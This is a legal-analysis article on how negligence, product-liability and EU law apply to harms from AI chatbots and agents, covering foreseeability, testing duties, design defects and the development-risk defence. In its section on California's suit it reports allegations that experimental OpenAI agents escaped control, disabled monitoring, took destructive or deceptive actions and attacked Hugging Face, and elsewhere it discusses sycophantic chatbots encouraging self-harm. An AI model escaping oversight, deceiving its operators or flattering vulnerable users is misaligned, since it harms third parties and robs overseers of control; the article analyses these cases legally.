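On this view, unpredictability is itself the hazard. The argument is better than the defence's, but its third premise can make the test too broad. If a model "might do anything", every injury is foreseeable and the test excludes none. A court would want the plaintiff to name a kind of harm and show that it was likely enough for a reasonable person to guard against. She would also have to identify something a careful maker would have done differently.

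Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly the judge describes it, and judges have no formula for choosing the description. A developer can easily foresee that a chatbot will give dangerous help to a disturbed user, but not that a particular student will ask a particular question on the morning of an attack.

### A dog, a chemical and a chatbot

Suppose an animal shelter gives a stray dog to a family with a toddler without assessing the dog or telling them it hasn't. Nobody at the shelter can predict whether this dog will bite, but a bite is still foreseeable because people know a lot about dogs in general. Not knowing the dog's temper is a reason for the shelter to take more care, and an assessment costs little.

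An untested chemical is a harder case, because its maker may have no familiar class of accidents to reason from. In the English case *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but it hurt nobody. A minute or two later, the heat caused a chemical change in the cover that nobody had known could happen, and the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable, because the eruption was a different kind of accident from a splash.

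A year earlier, in *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Britain's highest court had ruled for a boy burned when a paraffin lamp exploded at an unattended manhole. The judges reasoned that burns from a lamp were foreseeable even if an explosion was not. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and neither binds an American court. But the employer in *Doughty* had no reason to suspect that the cover was dangerous, while a developer that has publicly said its model may behave in unexpected ways cannot claim it had no reason to suspect danger.

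Harm from chatbots has become easier to foresee over time. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could have argued that few people knew what months of conversation with a chatbot might do to a vulnerable teenager. That argument is much weaker for a model released in late 2026, after years of complaints about self-harm, delusions and dangerous medical advice. The developer still cannot predict each conversation, but it knows what kinds of harm can occur. The defence that harm was unforeseeable is strongest for the first injury of a new kind, caused by a capability that earlier models lacked.

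### What legal scholars disagree about

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee argued that legal tests based on what someone intended or foresaw can fail when a machine reaches decisions that its creators can neither explain nor anticipate. He proposed a sliding scale, on which courts would relax the usual requirements of intent and causation as a system became more opaque and people supervised it less. A company that let an opaque system run by itself would then find it harder to use its own ignorance as a defence.

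Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) examines people who rely on AI, such as doctors. A diagnostic tool may be useful because it finds patterns that no doctor can see, so the doctor cannot tell when it is wrong. If following the tool was reasonable, an injured patient may be unable to show that the doctor was careless. This argument is a weaker defence for the developer, which can test the tool on thousands of past cases and tell doctors how often it fails.

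Bryan Choi's *Crashworthy Code* (2019) assumes that complex software will fail in ways its programmers did not foresee. Choi suggests that courts focus less on whether a programmer should have caught a particular error and more on whether the maker limited the damage. His model is the law on car crashes. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the company argued that collisions were not an intended use of its cars. The appeal court held that collisions are a foreseeable part of driving, so a carmaker must take reasonable care to design for them. Similarly, a developer that cannot predict what its agents will do can restrict which systems they can reach. This approach is more practical than the others because a jury can judge a restriction on access without understanding the model's internal workings.

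Gabriel Weil thinks negligence is too weak a standard. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that a developer might take every reasonable precaution available and still cause a disaster, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe. The harm would be foreseeable, but the victims could not show carelessness. Weil proposes two changes that would go well beyond the ordinary rules. He would apply strict liability to advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. He would also allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness, so that developers sued over smaller harms would pay for the risk of catastrophes too large for any company to compensate.

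In a 2024 primer from the research organisation RAND, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey put more weight on existing law. They warn developers that they already face substantial liability under ordinary tort rules, particularly if they neglect safety practices common in the industry, but acknowledge considerable uncertainty about how courts will apply them. The writers discussed here disagree more about what to do when a developer could foresee the harm but had no good way to prevent it than about whether AI harm is foreseeable.

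### How uncertainty affects the duty to take precautions

Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

where B is the cost (the "burden") of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Juries rarely do this arithmetic. They usually hear an instruction about what a reasonably careful person would do, but the formula shows why uncertainty about P does not excuse a maker.

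A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million users. Each year it seriously harms either 1 user in 10 million or 1 in 100,000, and the developer thinks these two rates are equally likely. Each harm costs $5 million. A precaution that costs $50 million a year would remove the risk.

| True yearly rate | Harms a year | Yearly loss without the precaution | Yearly cost of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | $5 million | $50 million |
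| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $500 million | $50 million |

If the developer knew that the lower rate was correct, it would not owe the precaution. If it knew that the higher rate was correct, it clearly would. Since it doesn't know, it has to average the two:

½ × $5 million + ½ × $500 million = $252.5 million

That is about five times the cost of the precaution, so the developer should take it. Even a fairly optimistic developer would have to. If *q* is the probability that the higher rate is correct, the precaution pays for itself when

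5(1 − q) + 500q > 50

which is true whenever *q* is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

The developer could also test the model first. Suppose a test would reveal the true rate with certainty. The developer would then skip the precaution at the lower rate and accept a loss of $5 million, or pay $50 million for the precaution at the higher rate. Its average cost would be

½ × $5 million + ½ × $50 million = $27.5 million

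Without the test, the developer's best choice is to pay $50 million for the precaution. The test is therefore worth up to $22.5 million. It would be worth more, about $41 million, to a developer that put the chance of the higher rate at 1 in 11, because that developer is the least sure whether it needs the precaution.

Real tests are less informative. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, the developer would need to watch 300,000 users for a year and see no serious harm to rule out the higher rate at the usual confidence level. If the higher rate were true, about three of those users would be seriously harmed, which is a good reason to learn as much as possible from simulated conversations before releasing the model.

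The example also assumes that a precaution exists. If the only way to remove the risk is to keep the model off the market, B includes everything its users would lose, and the developer may have no duty to withhold it. This is Weil's objection to negligence, expressed numerically.

### The duty to test

Long before chatbots, American courts ruled that manufacturers could not plead ignorance of dangers they had failed to test for. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and developed two lung diseases, asbestosis and mesothelioma. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), a federal appeal court applying Texas law upheld a verdict against the manufacturers for failing to warn him. It held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field, keep up with scientific discoveries and test its product as thoroughly as the danger warrants. None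 of the manufacturers had tested how their insulation affected the workers who installed it, so they could not defend themselves by saying they were unaware of what tests would have shown.

*Borel* helps a plaintiff whose injury came from a danger that ordinary testing would have found. If a developer released a companion chatbot for teenagers without checking how it responded to talk of suicide, "we could not predict what it would say" is a poor answer, because the developer could have tested those responses. The case helps less when no available test would have revealed the problem. Researchers had been publishing evidence about asbestos for decades, so the plaintiff in *Borel* could point to what the manufacturers would have learned if they had investigated.

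In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1999), a later breast implant case, a California appeal court refused to recognise a separate duty to carry out long-term tests when nobody could say what those tests would have found. A plaintiff in California therefore needs an expert who can describe a feasible test, show that it would probably have exposed the danger, and explain what a careful company would then have changed. An executive's admission that testing was inadequate is not enough. The plaintiff's best evidence may come from running that test now on the version of the model that injured her, if the company has kept it. Whether a company could avoid liability by deliberately not testing is a separate problem.

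### California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

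Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. He also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the experimental versions and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. This is the plaintiff's argument from unpredictability, which holds that a developer can foresee harm if it knows its model is unpredictable and the model has access to the internet.

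Bonta is not suing for negligence, however. He is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, partly over allegedly misleading safety promises, and for public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. He wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he also seeks repayment of people's losses and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A win for California would not automatically settle whether OpenAI was negligent towards Hugging Face.

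The most damaging allegation, made by Bonta, is that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If OpenAI's staff saw those signs and carried on, the company had actual notice of the danger, whereas if they missed them, the case is about poor monitoring. The difference would matter a lot in a claim for punitive damages, which requires conscious disregard.

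Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission would normally be admissible against the company, though OpenAI could dispute what the number means. To prove that the July attack was foreseeable, California would have to show how many of these incidents preceded it and how serious they were. An agent that opened a forbidden file would be much weaker evidence than one that attacked another company. Bonta also cites two disclosures that OpenAI made after the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI said in early October that agents had been able to disable monitoring, and a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Because of their timing, these disclosures support an order to prevent future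 attacks better than they support a claim about what OpenAI knew in July.

OpenAI could answer that it had underestimated the models' hacking ability, as Brockman said. This might persuade a court that the company did not expect an attack on such a scale. It would be less likely to persuade a court that the company did not expect this general kind of harm, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. On the current allegations, California has the better argument on foreseeability.

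OpenAI has publicly replied that the suit singles it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It also told reporters that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is hard to use as an argument against foreseeability, because a challenge that every laboratory has identified was known at least from the time they identified it. It works better as an argument that OpenAI was as careful as its competitors. But Hand rejected that as a complete defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where the owners of two tugboats had not given them working radios to receive storm warnings. Few other owners had done so either, but he wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

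Whether OpenAI was testing the model or had released it also affects which claims are available. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced a demand by 15 states, the Pennsylvania Attorney General said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. California describes agents that escaped during research. If California is right, a strict product liability claim would be difficult, because such a claim normally requires the defendant to have put the product on the market. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim in negligence, where foreseeability matters.

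Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December. No court had ruled on Bonta's claims by early December.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner had talked to ChatGPT for months about his loneliness, suicide, guns and earlier school shootings. It also alleges that he asked when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT never passed any of these conversations to a person for review. "OpenAI knew this would happen," Joshi said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

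At least one other woman has sued in the same court. Madison Askins, whom the gunman wounded, names Altman personally as a defendant in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. If he remains in the case, she can use his public statements as evidence against him without having to show that he was speaking for OpenAI.

OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. According to Law360, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman, Ikner, planned, and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. Executives have admitted limited understanding of their models, but this argument concerns a customer's intentions, which can be secret from the maker of even the simplest product. Proof that OpenAI does not understand its own model would not show that it could have known what Ikner intended.

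Joshi has two replies. The first is that OpenAI should have realised from Ikner's messages that he was dangerous. But a court may hesitate to treat messages stored on a company's servers as messages that someone at the company has read. In her second reply, she alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged, even those who showed delusions and hostility, and that ChatGPT's responses to Ikner were a foreseeable result. She lists precautions that she says OpenAI knew about, including software that detects dangerous intent and a route to human review. This theory does not require OpenAI to have known about Ikner, only that some users would plan violence.

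Joshi could find support in section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law. Under that section, a third person's crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a building's main door unlocked in a dangerous area may still be liable after a burglary. OpenAI's best response is probably that answering questions is less closely connected to a shooting than leaving a door unlocked is to a burglary, particularly when some of the answers are easy to find elsewhere. Causation would be a serious obstacle for Joshi even if the court accepted that violence by some users was foreseeable.

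Joshi's use of OpenAI's admissions is less convincing. She quotes the company's acknowledgement that it released an update to its GPT-4o model after some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and that those testers had noticed a "blind spot" in its other evaluations. OpenAI released that update on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting, so it cannot have affected Ikner's conversations. The admission may still help to show that OpenAI's tests already had a gap when he was using ChatGPT, but Joshi would need evidence for that. She also relies on criticism of how OpenAI tested two models that it released on 16 April, the day before the attack. Those models could have affected only his last conversations.

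Joshi may be unable to present another of her quotations to a jury in its current form. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we don't yet have strong scientific knowledge for fixing these models". Joshi describes him as a former employee, and the federal rule covers only statements that employees make while they hold the job. If he said this after leaving, she would normally have to call him as a witness, and OpenAI could cross-examine him.

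The litigation has since moved on to free speech. A widow has told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on OpenAI's motion had been reported by early December 2026. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation and brought what Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first lawsuit by a state against OpenAI and Altman.

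If the judge follows *McCain*, the plaintiff may be able to establish a duty by showing only that ChatGPT created a general risk of this kind. The details of Ikner's conversations would then be part of the dispute over causation. The *Garcia* court applied the same duty rule and let a negligence claim against Character.AI proceed. But in that case the product allegedly harmed its own user, Garcia's son, while Chabba was a bystander whom a user shot.

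## Defect: whether not knowing how a product works makes it defective

A plaintiff who cannot prove that a developer was careless may still be able to prove that its product was defective. The usual American tests for a defect concern how safely a product performs, so a maker's ignorance of how its product works is not a defect in itself. Admissions of limited understanding still affect what each side can prove. But the plaintiff first has to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product.

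### Whether a chatbot is a product

The best-known ruling on this point is *Garcia*, from May 2025. Character Technologies told the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida that its app was a service. Florida's product law follows section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Judge Anne Conway therefore looked at other courts' rulings. Courts had generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, for instance in suits over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But in 2022 a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver, who claimed that the app had distracted the driver. That claim concerned the app's design, not any idea it conveyed.

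Garcia objected to what the characters had said to her son about sex and suicide, and to the app's design. The app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these, because the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

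That reasoning favors plaintiffs, since almost any harmful conversation depends on some feature of the app. It also leaves open the hard case of sycophancy. The National Law Review reports that the families suing over ChatGPT complain of its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to agree with users and flatter them. A lawyer could call this tendency a design choice, because training produced it. But it appears only in what the chatbot says, and the same weights produce both the tone and the content of an answer.

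Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at such an early stage. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to a language model. An executive's admission that nobody knows why the model picks one word over another could make it harder for the company to claim those words as its own message. The company could still argue that users have a right to receive the words, regardless of who or what chose them.

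No jury decided whether the features Garcia complained about were defects. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court filings did not disclose the terms.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling matters. Conway decided whether the chatbot was a product for some of the claims, although she could have revised her answer later. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in an article on Mondaq, understated this by describing the question as having "remained open". Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. He also thought plaintiffs'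 lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

The rulings reported since then in the ChatGPT cases have been procedural. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* while a related state case went ahead (Daily Journal, 2026). *Lyons* concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The following month, in a suit over another man's suicide, Google argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Congress could settle the matter by statute. The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*).

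### Two tests for a bad design

Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute approved in 1997, contains the test that most states use in some form. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and if leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers call this a risk-utility test because the jury compares what the alternative would have saved with what it would have cost, including any loss of usefulness. In the notation of Hand's formula, the maker should have adopted the alternative if

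B < (P − P′) × L

where P is the probability of harm with the actual design, P′ is the probability with the alternative, and B is the alternative's extra cost. Criticising the product is not enough. As FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains, the plaintiff must prove that a feasible alternative would have prevented the accident.

The consumer-expectation test does not require proof of a reasonable alternative design. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the 1997 Restatement, rejected the test as unworkable on its own. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, they defend their own requirement of such proof as the majority rule in American case law, though they exempt some cases from it.

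Florida and California, the two states that matter most for chatbots, do not follow them. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corp.* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectation test and refused to make plaintiffs prove an alternative design. California lets plaintiffs use either the consumer-expectation test or a risk-utility test. Its risk-utility test, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), is unusually favourable to plaintiffs because once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

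A developer's admission can therefore help different sides in different states.

| What the developer admits | Risk-utility test | Consumer-expectation test |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained mechanism | Helps the defendant if the plaintiff's case depends on which part of the model failed; otherwise irrelevant | Irrelevant, since consumers judge performance |
| Unpredicted behaviour | Helps the defendant against a new kind of harm, because only foreseeable risks count | Helps the defendant if ordinary users already expect erratic answers |
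| Incomplete control | Helps the plaintiff argue for restrictions around the model; helps the defendant deny that better training would have worked | Helps the defendant only if ordinary users know about it |
| Inadequate measurement | Helps the plaintiff in California, where the maker must justify the design; elsewhere she may lack the same data | Irrelevant, since testing is the maker's conduct |

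The entry on inadequate measurement could matter a good deal in San Francisco, because a developer that has said its tests cannot show how dangerous a model is will have trouble proving that the model's benefits outweigh the danger. The developer would probably rely on records of actual use, which show how often users were harmed even if nobody can explain why.

Under the consumer-expectation test, much depends on who counts as an ordinary consumer. Few ChatGPT users have read Amodei's essay, so it probably did not change what they expect. Years of news about chatbots inventing facts may well have changed it, but people who expect factual errors do not necessarily expect a chatbot to encourage them to die. A company's marketing can also raise expectations. According to Garcia's complaint, Character.AI's app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds until August 2024.

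California restricts the consumer expectations test to failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the state's Supreme Court held that jurors could not use the test to decide how a car's wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision. But the court said consumers do expect cars not to explode while idling at a stoplight. Cars are complicated in both examples, so whether the test applies depends on the kind of failure. The parents in *Raine*, who rely on this test, can argue that jurors need no expert to judge a chatbot that helps a teenager plan suicide. A company whose AI agent misconfigured its servers would have more trouble using it.

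### Naming a safer design when nobody can explain the failure

Section 2(b) looks like a serious obstacle for someone injured by a language model. Nobody can identify the weights that produced a sentence the way an engineer can identify a ruptured fuel tank and design a better one. Developers may use this to argue that their products do not fit the test. The National Law Review noted in May 2026 that developers could say a model's output is not linked to any "specific, pinpointable programming".

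This argument is weaker than it seems, because a plaintiff needs to show that a different design would have been safer, and she can do that by comparing results. A factory worker who loses a finger in a press can propose a guard over the blade without explaining why his hand slipped. Someone suing over a chatbot can likewise propose changes without altering the model's internal workings, such as a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it, an age limit, a rule that ends conversations about suicide and offers a crisis line, or a return to an earlier version of the model.

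Suppose an expert replays the same dangerous conversation 1,000 times. The original model gives a harmful reply 40 times, and a filter stops 36 of those 40. The expert has shown that a safer design existed, and did not have to explain any of the replies to do so. If the reply that reached the victim was typical of the 40, the filter would have had a 90 per cent chance of stopping it, well above the usual standard of more likely than not. If the filter had stopped only 16 of the 40, the chance would be 40 per cent and the plaintiff would normally lose on causation, even though the filter made the product safer.

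An earlier version of the model requires a different comparison, because it would have written its own reply. Showing that it would probably have answered safely proves little, since even the model at issue answered safely 960 times out of 1,000. The plaintiff would have to show that the earlier version gave harmful replies much less often. She may also have to find out whether it was worse in other ways.

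The jury would also weigh the filter's drawbacks. It might block a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a suicide, and a developer could measure how often this happens. An age limit requires some adults to prove their age before using the product, and it doesn't protect vulnerable adults.

A company's later changes can show that a safer design was practical. JURIST reports that Character.AI has since added parental controls and banned under-18s from open-ended chat. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days and restored the previous version, so anyone harmed in the meantime could point to a design the company already had. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove a defect, but they can use those measures to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it. The families have an advantage in California's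 state courts, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that the corresponding state rule does not apply to strict product liability. Later safeguards can therefore be evidence of the defect itself.

Plaintiffs still have to specify what was defective and how. According to the law firm Dechert, a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed parents' product claims against YouTube and TikTok in *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), partly because the parents had not clearly identified the product or the defect. A complaint would probably fail for the same reason if it called a chatbot defective because its maker does not understand it.

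A plaintiff could propose an explainable model as the safer design. This might work against a program that calculates drug doses, if a simple formula would have done the job nearly as well. It is a poor argument against a general chatbot, because nobody knows how to build a fully explainable one that is as capable as current ones. An explainable chatbot that could do much less would look more like a different product than a safer design of the same one.

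### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Under section 3 of the 1997 Restatement, a jury may infer that a product was defective without proof of the specific defect. If a new car's brakes fail on the drive home from the dealer, for example, the buyer does not have to identify the faulty part. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have been caused solely by something other than a defect present at the time of sale. The rule exists for failures that nobody can explain, so not knowing how the product failed does not prevent the inference.

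The rule fits some AI failures much better than others. If a user tells an AI agent to sort her photographs and it deletes them all, the agent has plainly failed to do its job. A false statement by a chatbot is a weaker case, because every language model makes some false statements, however carefully its developer built it. A developer could cite Pichai's remark that nobody has solved hallucination to argue that errors do not ordinarily indicate a defect. The plaintiff would answer that a fault common to every product on the market is still a fault, but she would then be challenging the design and might need to propose an alternative one. The developer could also blame the user, since someone who spent hours prompting the model to ignore its rules may have been the sole cause of its output.

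Admissions of incomplete control could also support a claim of manufacturing defect. Under section 2(a) of the Restatement, a product has such a defect if it "departs from its intended design", and California's jury instruction also covers a product that differs from its maker's specifications. OpenAI publishes a specification of how it wants its models to behave. If the company admits that it cannot make its models follow the specification reliably, a plaintiff could argue that a harmful answer departs from the intended design, and she would not need to show an alternative design.

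A court may well reject the argument that a statement of goals counts as the design. A manufacturing defect normally distinguishes a bad unit from the good ones, but every user of the same model version gets a copy of the same weights. The argument would also mean that any product that fell short of its maker's goals had a manufacturing defect. Ford did not intend the Pinto's fuel tank to rupture, yet lawyers treated the tank as badly designed.

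### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, like blasting or keeping a pet tiger that bites off a neighbour's hand. If courts accepted this, a plaintiff would not have to prove a defect.

The modern version of the rule, in section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm, has two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. When developers admit that their control is incomplete, as Amodei has, they concede that care does not remove the risk, which bears on the first condition. The same concession could help the developer in a negligence case.

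*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990) shows why a developer's admission would help plaintiffs. A railway tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical near Chicago, and the railway company argued that the manufacturer that had shipped it was strictly liable. The federal appeal court disagreed, with Judge Richard Posner reasoning that negligence law was adequate because careful people could have prevented the leak. An AI developer would find this argument harder to make after telling the public that careful people cannot yet prevent accidents involving its systems.

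But the concession does not prove everything the rule requires. Admitting that a risk remains does not show that it is highly significant, and a poorly measured risk could be larger or smaller than it appears. The plaintiff would need evidence of serious harm, or of capabilities that could cause it. The harm must also be physical, so theft of data, as in the attack on Hugging Face, might not qualify. A developer would also argue that AI is now about as common as driving. Weil's answer depends on describing the activity as training and deploying frontier models, which only a few companies do, and a judge could reasonably accept either description.

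John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects to strict liability as a policy. Quoted in JURIST, he accuses its supporters of "epistemological arrogance" for assuming that courts can weigh all its consequences. He fears that it would discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but hard to see. Suppose a system brings the public $100 million in benefits and causes $30 million in harm, while its developer earns only $20 million from it. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would withdraw the system, and the public would lose a net $70 million. The developer would withdraw it only because it captures so little of the benefit. A government could respond by subsidising such systems instead of leaving their victims to pay.

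Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung accept a role for tort law, but mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers imposing risks on other people. A regulator has to know which precautions to require, whereas a developer facing strict liability has a reason to look for them itself. That is an advantage when nobody yet knows which precautions work. For catastrophes that no company could pay for, Weil relies partly on punitive damages, and his February talk at Harvard (2026) also included compulsory liability insurance that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A court or a legislature would still have to adopt his proposal.

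### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. Its preamble extends this to AI systems and software used over the internet, but excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. European courts may therefore face a version of Conway's problem of separating an app from the ideas in it.

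The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, including the models people were using in early December. Lawyers will probably argue about whether a major update turns an old chatbot into a new product. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. A family could therefore sue if an AI agent deleted its photographs, but a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

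A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Among other things, the court considers how the product's ability to keep learning affects it. The claimant does not have to propose a safer design, though she could use one as evidence. She must prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but Article 10 helps her in several ways:

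- If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a proper request, the court presumes a defect.
- If the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, it also presumes a defect.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, it presumes causation.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causation is likely, the court must presume whichever of them she could not prove.

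A developer's admission would help a claimant most with the last presumption. If Anthropic's chief executive has written that nobody can say exactly why a model produced the words it did, the company's lawyers can hardly claim that an ordinary user could easily find out why. But the claimant may not even need the admission. DataGuidance explains that the preamble requires a claimant to argue, not prove, that proof is excessively difficult, and that the claimant need not explain the AI system's particular characteristics.

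The claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a word the directive does not define. The presumption may therefore help her more in some countries than in others. German judges ordinarily require something close to certainty, so having to show only likelihood would substantially lower her burden. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption adds little there if "likely" means more likely than not.

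The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. But to show that something else caused the harm, it may need to explain how the product works, which it has said it cannot do. It could still use test results, or a record showing that the user had bypassed its safeguards.

### Whether ignorance supports the development-risk defence

Article 11(1)(e) gives manufacturers a defence if they prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. At first reading, an executive's statement that nobody understands these models seems to describe this situation.

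However, the company's own knowledge is irrelevant. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar words in the 1985 directive as referring to the most advanced knowledge available, not to what the producer knew or what its industry normally did. That knowledge must have been accessible when the product went on sale. A developer would therefore lose the defence if a published method from another laboratory could have revealed the defect. Unpublished research inside a rival company probably would not count.

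The defence also depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether anyone could explain it. If a model encourages one suicidal test user in fifty to harm himself, ordinary testing can reveal it. Being unable to explain why the model does this therefore does little to support the company's defence. Failing to predict the behaviour is more relevant but far from enough, because the company has to show that testing could not have revealed the defect.

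The English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001) suggests that a general admission could even defeat the defence. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The High Court, applying British legislation based on the 1985 directive, rejected the defence because the risk was known. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice cannot use the defence by arguing that it could not tell which answer would be dangerous. The decision does not bind courts in the EU, and some may find it too harsh.

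The defence remains plausible for a kind of failure that no researcher had seen or had a method to detect. Even then, a developer that still controls a hosted chatbot is in a weaker position, because Article 11 refers both to the time when the product went on the market and to the period in which the manufacturer controlled it. A claimant could argue that the developer loses the defence if it keeps running the model unchanged after researchers publish a way to find the flaw. A separate defence, for defects that appear after release, does not cover software or updates within the manufacturer's control.

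The answer may also depend on where the victim lives. Under Article 18, countries that already hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects can keep their rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence altogether under the 1985 directive, while Spain excluded it for food and medicines. A country that wants a new exclusion, such as one for AI systems, must limit it to specific categories of product and show that it is proportionate and serves the public interest.

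Member states also had until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, an injured person there generally cannot enforce it against a private company, because EU directives do not by themselves impose duties on private parties. After the deadline, national courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, which may help claimants in countries that missed it.

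## The duty to warn of risks that are not understood

A developer may have had a duty to warn people about its chatbot's risks even if it could not have made the chatbot safer. Under section 2(c) of the 1997 Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and their absence made the product not reasonably safe. Comment m, one of the drafters' notes to that section, limits the duty to risks that makers of such products knew or should have known about. Courts that follow it assume a maker knows whatever reasonable testing would have shown.

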